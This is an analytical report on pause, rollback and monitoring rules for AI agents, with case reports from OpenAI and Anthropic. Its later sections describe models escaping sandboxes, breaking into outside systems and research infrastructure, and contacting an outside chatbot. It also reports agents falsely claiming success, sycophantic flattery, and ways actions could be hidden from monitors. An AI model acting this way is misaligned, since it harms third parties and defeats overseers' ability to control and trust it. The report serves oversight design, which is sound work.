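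The same reasoning applies to pausing a whole deployment, except that a pause can prevent harm even if nobody does the work in the meantime. If the team goes back to an earlier version with the same fault, the pause disrupts work without bringing any benefit. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) makes the general point that detection is worthwhile only if something acts on it.

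### Errors found late

A pause rule can count only the errors that someone has found. Suppose the team finds half of the serious errors on the day they happen and the rest weeks later. The team would then normally count one error a day, or three if the error rate tripled. With a daily limit of six, it would take about 12 days to detect the change instead of 1.8. Lowering the limit to four would reduce this to 2.8 days but cause a false pause about once every 53 days.

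Longer delays can make a rule useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm on a model that was gradually getting worse. When the correct answers were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With a delay of a week it went off several steps later, and with a delay of a month it never went off during the simulation. Long delays are common. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents involving AI and other software, and 53 percent had raised no alert. People discovered those through audits, complaints or manual reviews, typically weeks or months later. An agent's own reports are a poor substitute for this feedback. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming success.

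Teams sometimes watch for unusual inputs while they wait for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with delays of 30 to 180 days. The signals caught every simulated shift in the kinds of transaction coming in. They missed changes where the transactions looked the same but different ones were fraudulent. A comparable case for an agent would be a change in company policy that makes its usual answer to a familiar request wrong. Only someone who checks a sample of finished work would find that quickly.

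The team should record errors discovered late under the day they happened and the version that made them. Otherwise an audit that uncovers ten old errors could trigger a pause of a version that made none of them.

### When the detector changes

The error count may rise because reviewers are looking harder. If they normally find half the errors and start finding all of them after an incident, the count doubles although the agent is no worse. With the limit of four, they would then pause a healthy agent about once a week. It is more dangerous when reviewers stop paying attention, because the count falls even if the agent is no better.

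AI judges also change, sometimes because their provider updates them without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. Because the examples never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. After Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset. However, the judge has to rescore the examples often enough. In a test with only 50 examples, where the judge rescored one example after every 20 new items, the method wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 98 of 120 runs in which the judge had changed. A team that trusted those results might have rolled back an agent that was working properly.

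An unchanged monitor can behave differently when the agent it watches changes. In Modgil's study, the score decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. When the agent acted every second, the simple alarm stayed on almost constantly after the first trigger, but it almost never went off when the agent acted once a minute or less. A CUSUM chart that counted actions instead of seconds gave the same result at every speed. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, switching to a stronger planning model tripled the false-alarm rate, so a team should recalculate its limits whenever it changes the agent.

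Recalculating pause thresholds automatically from recent results is riskier. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compared two ways of updating the limit on a monitor for robot failures. When every attempt updated the limit, the monitor flagged only 29 percent of failures, because each failure made the next one look more normal. When only successful attempts updated it, the monitor flagged 94 percent, but false alarms rose from 0.5 to 8 percent. A team makes the same mistake if it resets its agent's "normal" error rate every month from the previous month's count. Serious errors could then rise gradually from two a day to six a day over the course of a year without ever triggering a pause.

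## Written pause and rollback rules in engineering, products and law

Software teams wrote pause rules long before AI agents existed. The best known is the *error budget*, which comes from site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for keeping large services running. An error budget is the amount of failure a team allows a service in a given period. Once the service has used it up, the team stops riskier activity, such as releasing new features, until reliability recovers.

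### Error budgets

A team sets its error budget from a reliability target, which engineers call a service-level objective. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that aims to handle 99.9 percent of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 failures. If it exceeds that, the team halts all releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. The team must also hold a formal review after any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget.

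The freeze stops changes to the service but leaves it running. This makes sense for ordinary software because changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages, according to Thurgood. But an agent can make serious errors when nobody has changed anything, so freezing only its updates would leave a failing agent running.

A freeze can also continue after the fault is fixed. Suppose the game service normally fails 400 times in four weeks and then has one outage with 700 failures. Even if engineers fix the cause within an hour, the total stays at about 1,100 until the day of the outage leaves the four-week window. Google Cloud (2018) still recommends a rolling window because the response to an outage then depends less on the date it happened. In a worked example from Google Cloud that allows more judgement, one outage uses 70 percent of a 30-day budget, but the policy requires nothing further if engineers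 consider that kind of problem rare enough or adequately fixed.

A team that waits until the budget is gone reacts late, so Google also uses alerts based on the *burn rate*. This is how fast a service is using its budget relative to the pace that would use it up exactly at the end of the period. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests paging an engineer when a service has burned its budget at 14.4 times that pace for one hour, or at 6 times that pace for six hours. Over a 30-day period, which has 720 hours, the first uses 14.4/720, or 2 percent, of the budget, and the second uses 5 percent. At the faster rate, the whole budget would last 50 hours. The alert also checks a shorter window, such as the last five minutes, so that it stops soon after the errors do.

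These settings can work badly for agents. With a 90 percent target, even a total outage burns the budget at only 10 times the sustainable rate, so the alert set at 14.4 times that rate can never go off. If an agent expected to fail a tenth of its tasks began to fail all of them, its team would wait more than three hours for the slower alert. At low volume, alerts can go off too easily. A service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9 percent target is allowed about seven failures a month, so a single failure uses 13.9 percent of the budget and triggers a page at once.

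### Tying an agent's independence to its budget

Some proposals from 2026 use the remaining budget to decide how much an agent may do alone. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, count policy breaches, invented actions and cost overruns against the budget as well as ordinary failures. They make the agent's autonomy a function of what is left,

*a*(*t*) = *g*(*B*(*t*)),

where *B* is the remaining budget and *g* never falls as *B* rises. The team gives the agent more scope while the budget is healthy and sends more of its work to human reviewers as the budget shrinks. When the budget runs out, the team stops expanding the agent's scope altogether.

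The agent from the previous section does 1,000 tasks a day and normally makes two serious errors a day. A target of 99.7 percent gives it a 30-day budget of 90 serious errors, of which it normally uses about 60. The team might let it work alone while more than 15 errors remain in the budget, review every change to production once 15 or fewer remain, and review everything when none remain. Telukunta and colleagues leave such numbers to each organisation. Their studies classify past failures, available tools and public deployments, so they don't test whether such a rule reduces the harm agents do.

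The team would also have to count the errors that reviewers catch, to avoid the masking problem that Azevedo describes. Otherwise, closer review would make the budget recover, and the agent would regain its independence under the rule without having improved.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) adds that autonomy uses up human attention as well as money and the reliability budget. It suggests choosing the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting weighted penalties for computing, expected failures and people's time. Each organisation sets its own weights. Attention is likely to be scarcest when the reliability budget runs out. If reviewers can handle 100 tasks a day and the rule suddenly requires them to review all 1,000, they will either approve most of them without reading or create a backlog that amounts to a pause.

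Like a daily limit, an error budget doesn't reliably catch rare, severe failures. Deleting a production database counts as only one error out of 90, about 1 percent of the budget. *Alerting on SLOs* acknowledges that an alert based on the budget comes too late when individual failures are serious enough to investigate one by one.

Averages can also hide errors that spread from one agent to others. If 100 errors lead to 200 further failures, the average is two, whether each error led to two failures or 99 led to one each and the last led to 101. Telukunta and colleagues recommend tracking the size of these chains, because a few very large ones can be an early warning while the average still looks normal.

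*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a separate budget for irreversible consequences of military agents' actions. Developers score each action from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and software keeps a running total. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, a human must authorise the agent to continue. The limit stays the same even if every action so far was correct. This fits the earlier result that overseers can infer very little about rare, severe errors from a clean record. But adding up the scores can still mislead, since twenty actions scored 0.05 use as much of the budget as one completely irreversible action scored 1.

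### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is an automatic rule that halts or restricts a system when the number or rate of failures passes a limit. *HiveMind* (2026), a system for scheduling many agents, includes a typical one. If at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, the breaker "opens" and rejects all new requests. After ten seconds it lets one test request through. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker opens again.

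AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar numbers in *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*. Its example cuts off a service after a 50 percent error rate in a 60-second window or five timeouts in a row, and attempts recovery every 30 seconds. These limits apply to outside services the agent depends on, such as a search tool, not to the agent's own mistakes. An agent that normally makes two serious errors in 1,000 tasks would have to become 250 times worse to reach 50 percent. One successful test request is also better evidence that a connection has been restored than that an agent's judgement has improved.

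The limits in Claude Code's auto mode respond to the agent's behaviour. After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. In Anthropic's tests, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, so unrelated false alarms would almost never produce three blocks in a row. Three in a row more likely mean that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or that the classifier keeps misjudging one kind of action.

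Both are good reasons to involve a person, even though Anthropic's paid testers were a much weaker check than the classifier. A user who knows that the agent was just blocked several times may read the next prompt more carefully, though Anthropic has not published a test of this.

Other breakers respond to a lack of progress. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a program when the real fault is in a database the program relies on. Each restart is permitted and may succeed, while the outage gets worse. The proposed breaker hands the problem to a human after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals by the security policy, or a change that doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. Podala Narasimha gives no number for "repeated" and reports no measurements.

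Hardly any evidence supports the particular numbers in these rules. Google calls its burn-rate settings "reasonable starting numbers", AWS offers 50 percent as an example, and *HiveMind* uses the same figure as its default. Anthropic's published tests measure the classifier's accuracy and don't compare a limit of three blocks with two or five. *Maat* (2026), a system for checking work that passes between agents, reports a test of its breaker. The breaker never tripped on a healthy series of agents and always tripped under an engineered chronic failure, and using it cost about 37 percent less than letting the failing agent run. The mechanism therefore works in two extreme cases, but limits matter most for agents that have become moderately worse.

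The numbers are therefore conventions, though sensible ones for their original purposes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) concludes from its experiments that the threshold for halting an agent must be based on measurements of each deployment. A team that copies a limit from elsewhere should at least test it against its own agent's past results first.

### Staged releases

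In a *staged release*, a team gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands only if it performs well. Google gives the example of a service that aims for 99.999 percent availability. If a faulty change caused a total outage, the service would use up its monthly allowance for failures in 26 seconds. If the change reached only 1 percent of users, this would take 43 minutes, which might be long enough to reverse it.

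A small first stage also limits what the team can learn. One percent of 1,000 tasks a day is 10 tasks, so the team would need a month to observe 300. Even if none of the 300 had a serious error, the team could conclude from the rule of three only that the new version's serious error rate was below about 1 percent, which is five times the normal rate of 0.2 percent. For rare errors, a first stage mainly limits the damage from a new version that is much worse.

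Teams can also expand an agent's authority in stages. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how Google does this for agents that respond to outages in its services. New agents investigate and propose repairs, but an engineer must approve each one. An agent may act alone on specific, well-defined problems only after it achieves a sustained and statistically significant success rate on cases that experts have checked. The paper doesn't give the success rate or the number of cases. One of these agents, AI Operator, currently handles minor incidents alone but needs approval for critical operations.

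Google's agents can lose authority much faster than they gain it. If a proposed action looks unusually risky at that moment, the control software sends it to an engineer, even if the agent would normally act alone. Engineers can also use an emergency "Red Button" to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw every agent's permission to act alone.

Anthropic rolled out auto mode in stages by type of customer. Its own staff already used it by default. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Large organisations and developers using the API still had to opt in, so that administrators had time to review it. The announcement gives dates for these stages but no error rate at which Anthropic would stop or reverse the rollout.

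### What a rollback has to reverse

Engineers can often fix a bad release of ordinary software by restoring the previous version. That may not be enough for an agent, because its behaviour also depends on its prompt, permissions and stored memory, and its actions may have changed other systems.

| Layer | How to reverse it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Return to the earlier version | The provider may have withdrawn it |
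| Prompt and tools | Restore the set that went with that model | An old prompt may not suit a newer model or tool |
| Permissions | Withdraw credentials and standing approvals | A half-finished task may fail |
| Memory | Restore an earlier copy | Correct information added since then is lost |
| Work in progress | Finish the step, cancel it or hand it over | Records may be left half changed |
| Completed actions | Restore a backup or take a corrective action | Some effects are permanent |

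Telukunta and colleagues recommend restoring code, prompts and policies as one unit, because the team has tested them together. Podala Narasimha recommends restoring the agent's memory too. If an attacker has planted a false instruction there, a restored model could read it and repeat the mistake. The memory store therefore needs dated copies and a record of where each entry came from.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when teams release dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version may also remove security patches added since. They favour switches that turn off a single faulty feature, and propose using AI to write quick repairs. A switch is safer when the team knows which feature is at fault. A quick repair is itself a little-tested change, and a team that has just lost confidence in one agent may not want another to write it.

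A pause rule also needs a plan for work in progress. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new format, and someone pauses it after 6,000. Cancelling the job leaves the records in two formats, but finishing it could damage another 4,000. If the agent groups its changes into small units that either complete or change nothing, the team can stop it between units. AWS recommends workflow software with *compensating transactions*, follow-up actions that cancel out earlier ones, such as a refund for a mistaken charge.

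Some actions can't be fully undone. A correction doesn't unsend an email, and changing a leaked password doesn't recover data someone has already copied. Podala Narasimha prefers to have agents propose changes, which people review and software then applies, keeping a full history. This makes most mistakes reversible before they happen but requires more review.

### Why teams rehearse

A rollback plan can fail because of changes made after it was written. Weber and Taneja (2026) write in *Making Agents More Consistent* that "an escape route never checked provides no assurance." In their design, the team can't promote a new version of a skill until software has checked that the fallback still works with the model, prompt, tools and data source it was built for. The slower original also keeps handling the unusual requests that the new version doesn't cover, so daily use shows whether it still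 works.

The alarm also needs testing. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes software that splits up an overloaded agent when its load stays above a limit. An early version recalculated the limit from all past loads, so under sustained overload the limit rose with the load and the software never reacted. The developers found the bug only when they ran the whole process. They then set a constant limit based on a measurement taken just after startup.

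AWS recommends quarterly exercises in which engineers deliberately cause failures outside production. It warns that recovery mechanisms that work individually may fail when several parts of a system break at once. Telukunta and colleagues also call for quarterly drills of the stop controls, with a record of how long each drill took. The time matters because an agent that takes one action a second will take 300 more if the responsible engineer needs five minutes to find the right control.

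Podala Narasimha wants a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's credentials, shuts it down, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions. In that design, revoking the credentials is enough even if the program keeps running, because the agent has no other way to change anything. A drill is a good way to check this, since someone may have given the agent a second password and forgotten about it.

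### Fixed rules or judgement

The simplest argument for fixed rules is speed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model how an AI company might supervise its internal coding agents. They found that delays can make an otherwise sound intervention useless, and they questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough given how fast agents act. At one action a second, an agent would take 1,800 actions in that time. An automatic limit could stop the agent within seconds if the limit is on something software can detect immediately.

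A written rule also commits the team before it is under pressure. After an incident, a team close to a launch has an incentive to dismiss the error as a fluke. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* quotes Google's description of the budget as "a clear, objective metric", and Thurgood presents the policy as permission to put reliability first when the data show that it is needed. The example policy has a named approver and a date for its next revision, about a year later, so the team can reconsider the limit calmly rather than during an outage. I find this argument about committing in advance the most convincing of the arguments.

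Rules can also make clear who is responsible. In *Identity-Bound Governance*, the software records why it halted an agent. If recovery isn't possible within set limits, a named person must sign a decision before the agent continues, and the software cannot produce that signature itself. A signature proves who decided but not that they looked at the evidence, so Weber and Taneja track how long reviewers take, how often they reject a change and whether they open the evidence. If reviewers approve within seconds and reject nothing for a quarter, the system no longer admits new versions without supervision.

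Many of these designs make restriction easier than expansion. Weber and Taneja let software reduce an agent's autonomy without permission but require a human to authorise every increase, because an unnecessary restriction usually causes delay, while an unjustified expansion can do permanent damage. Carlucci and colleagues found the reverse in the public frameworks they combined into their model. These frameworks specified who could expand a deployment but not who could contract it, and they mentioned a power to pause without assigning it to anyone. AI companies may have assigned these powers internally, but outsiders can't check.

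If restriction is automatic and expansion needs a busy person's signature, a good agent may stay restricted long after the evidence supports lifting the restriction. This is the hot-stove effect again. A rule can reduce this effect by setting a review deadline for each restriction.

The most common objection to pause rules is that they cause needless stoppages. The false-alarm calculations in the previous section show that even a sensible limit will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. Google Cloud also warns that if developers keep writing features they can't release during a freeze, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends. A team running an agent has the same problem if it holds back ten prompt changes during a pause and then releases them together. It would do better to release them one at a time.

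Fixed rules also give people a reason to under-report. If six serious errors trigger a pause, whoever classifies the sixth may be tempted to call it minor. Thurgood's policy requires the team to work on reliability when errors were wrongly left out of the count, but not when the errors affected no users. The chief technology officer settles disagreements. The policy also states that a freeze is not a punishment, which probably helps, but having someone outside the team classify a random sample of errors would be a stronger safeguard.

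The last objection is that a rule can't anticipate everything. Thurgood's policy exempts failures caused by a company-wide network problem from the extra reliability work, and Google Cloud lets engineers decide whether an outage is likely to recur. Every exception restores some judgement and some of the temptation the rule was supposed to remove. A reasonable compromise is to stop when the rule requires it and let a person decide when to resume, since a stop is urgent and a restart usually isn't. This argument rests on plausibility, because neither Thurgood nor Telukunta and colleagues compare teams that follow fixed rules with teams that rely on judgement.

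### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains duties to stop, suspend, correct and report. They apply to *high-risk* systems, which include some systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI built into some regulated products. The Act distinguishes between *providers*, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it in their work.

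| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that a human overseer can interrupt it and bring it to a halt in a safe state |
| 20 | Provider | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if there is reason to think it breaks the Act |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider and authorities if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
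| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

Article 73 shortens the deadline to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the four articles sets an error rate. Articles 20 and 26 depend on a judgement about what a provider or deployer has "reason to consider". A company therefore can't defend continued use of a dangerous system by showing that its error count was under an internal limit.

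Most of these duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14, 20 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Telukunta and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still gave the old date for Article 14.

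Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows as unchanged. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

According to Cuatrecasas, systems on the market before the relevant date get a further exemption until their design changes significantly. Agents change often, so many may lose the exemption quickly. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would be.

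Articles 20 and 73 of the EU AI Act can conflict when a provider plans a rollback. Article 20 calls for immediate correction. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider can prepare for both by having its rollback procedure save the model version, prompt, permissions, memory and logs before restoring anything.

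## Case reports: pauses and rollbacks that followed incidents

Written rules set out what companies intend to do after a failure. Since 2025, a few companies have also described what they did. OpenAI's accounts are particularly detailed. Its best-known rollback, in 2025, reversed a change to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. In 2026, it paused internal training and evaluation, which is only indirect evidence about agents in everyday use. But the staff in charge still had to decide how much to stop and what evidence would justify restarting.

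### A chat model withdrawn within days

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, as a quick partial fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for all users, a process that took about 24 hours.

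The faulty version of GPT‑4o was fully live for about three days before the rollback began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used it. The rollback restored the old model but could not undo what people had already done on the faulty version's advice.

Before the release, a few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the model scored well on standard tests and users in a small trial liked it. But the trial was badly suited to catching this fault. Training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial also judged it partly on such ratings, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well.

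No written rule covered sycophancy. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. A limit on serious errors would not have helped either, because nobody was counting flattery as an error. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good and the only evidence against a model is people's impressions of it. The software developer Simon Willison called the company's first statement thin but compared its longer account to a good outage postmortem (Willison, 2025). OpenAI did not say in the longer account who decided to release the update or who decided to withdraw it.

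### Stopping research work after an intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing its staff's access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use, the model had taken unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. Since the new tests were based on known failures, the monitoring after the restart was probably at least as important as the tests.

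That same month, OpenAI had a much more serious failure. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an internal service the models had misused became unstable on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

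OpenAI first stopped the work that could most easily repeat the failure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that it halted its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

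OpenAI said it slowed down because of the intrusion and because of preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at a level the company classes as critical. In the cost rule, the intrusion raised the estimated chance of a breakout (*p*) and the evidence about Astra raised the estimated harm from one (*L*), and either increase could justify more control.

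OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August and announced the two-week pause on 18 August. The announcement's wording suggests that the two weeks were already over by then. If so, OpenAI began the pause by 4 August, before it reached the Astra conclusion, and the intrusion is the more likely trigger. But OpenAI did not answer questions about when the slowdown had started or when it would return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*.

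OpenAI already had a rule for models as capable as Astra might be. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The rule is based on a model's capabilities rather than its track record, which is reasonable for rare, severe harms.

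The conditions for resuming depended on the type of work. Jobs involving Astra had to meet the strictest security requirements, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs had still not resumed. OpenAI set a vaguer condition for the largest training run, which was more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended.

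OpenAI also announced a new rule for alerts. Its monitoring software is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't need proof of a fault to do so.

The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. It depends partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. OpenAI told Fortune that it knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

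### An alarm that worked and a stop that failed

On 20 September 2026, about a month after OpenAI announced the rule, a research model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

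If the August rule covered this run, the teams should have paused it within about 45 minutes of the escape, unless they could show the alert was false. They took about two hours longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failed shutdown led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff who saw the run continue may have assumed it was allowed to. An automatic stop can make people less decisive when it fails, because they are used to leaving the decision to the software.

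OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. Reports differ on when the pause began. 日本時事新聞 dates it from 20 September, the day of the escape, to 1 October, which would mean the escape itself set it off. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, so publicity could have contributed. OpenAI may also have stopped some work immediately and widened the pause later.

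To decide whether it could resume training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

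OpenAI said that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that take more effort. The tests also measured how well the containment worked, not how inclined the models were to escape. OpenAI was stricter with the model that had escaped, abandoning its training and planning a new run with further alignment improvements.

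METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards. In late October, the groups said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of the evidence that it was safe to resume therefore came from OpenAI, which wanted to do so.

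KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that during the same pause, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. In April 2025, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. It may have learned to take such doubts more seriously, as it had promised, but the researchers in 2026 also spoke up eight days after an escape, when their warnings would have been much harder to dismiss.

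### OpenAI's new halt procedure

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the procedure. Each job receives a unique identifier when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system marks its identifier as terminated, and the software then refuses all further requests. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to help it handle the volume of requests.

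The stop does not depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often. If Control Room goes down, every research job loses its permission to use a model. OpenAI accepts these unnecessary interruptions so that no job can run without a working stop. Control Room covers only research because OpenAI already had ways to take down the models it serves to customers.

The 35-second halt begins only once a person or software has decided to stop the job. In September, much of the delay seems to have come from people who were unsure whether to stop it. If the alert had taken the same 15 minutes, human review 30 minutes and the halt 35 seconds, the run would have lasted about 46 minutes after the escape. An automatic decision would cut that to about 16 minutes.

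OpenAI now relies on such automatic decisions when a model in training reaches the internet. The monitoring software stops the job and calls in security staff, 日本時事新聞 reports from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Automatic stopping failed in September, so the company will need to keep testing it.

The November document also requires a safety review before each increase in a model's freedom. During training, models work without an internet connection because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A model must pass one review before staff can use it for ordinary work and another before its public release. In ordinary work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

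Raj adds that every research job involving agents needs an approved *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the job's risks are acceptable. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, says the company is still working towards safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Approval will therefore still depend heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the argument.

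### Carrying on after incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic initially said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's reason, which was that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause.

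That reason is hard to accept without more detail, because Anthropic had reported three intrusions less than three weeks earlier. Anthropic may have meant guardrails it had added since, or guardrails that protect work other than evaluations.

The frequency of the intrusions does not settle whether a pause was justified either. If each came from a single run, they happened in about one run in 47,000, which looks excellent as an average. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a check costs $2 and catches 80 percent of errors. Checking every run would then be worthwhile if an intrusion cost more than about $117,500, and a break-in at another company could easily cost that much. The low rate could therefore justify continuing only if better checks were added. The case for a full pause would have to rest on something else, such as doubt that those checks could catch the next intrusion.

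At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither an incident nor a reasonable concern about one had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The company used the time to work on safety and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

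A company can reasonably tighten control before anything goes wrong if it expects its next model to be able to do more damage. But this delay followed months of incidents at several companies, including Anthropic, and those incidents may have influenced it even if none directly caused it.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. A company that expects to fall behind whenever it pauses will tolerate more risk than one whose rivals would pause too. This is a good argument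 for shared standards, although a company under criticism also has an obvious reason to make it.

### What set off the responses

The severity of the known harm does not explain how much each company stopped.

| Incident | Known harm | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattering and sometimes risky replies | One version of the model, for all users |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | A break-in at another company | Research jobs with code or online tools, then some training |
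| September escape, 2026 | Unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models |
| Anthropic's intrusions, disclosed July 2026 | Break-ins at three organisations | No comparable pause at the time |

The September escape did little known damage, yet OpenAI's response was at least as broad as its response to the July Hugging Face intrusion. This was probably partly because a second escape after weeks of repairs was evidence that the repairs had not been enough. Outcome bias would have predicted a milder response, although the July intrusion had already shown how much damage a similar escape could cause.

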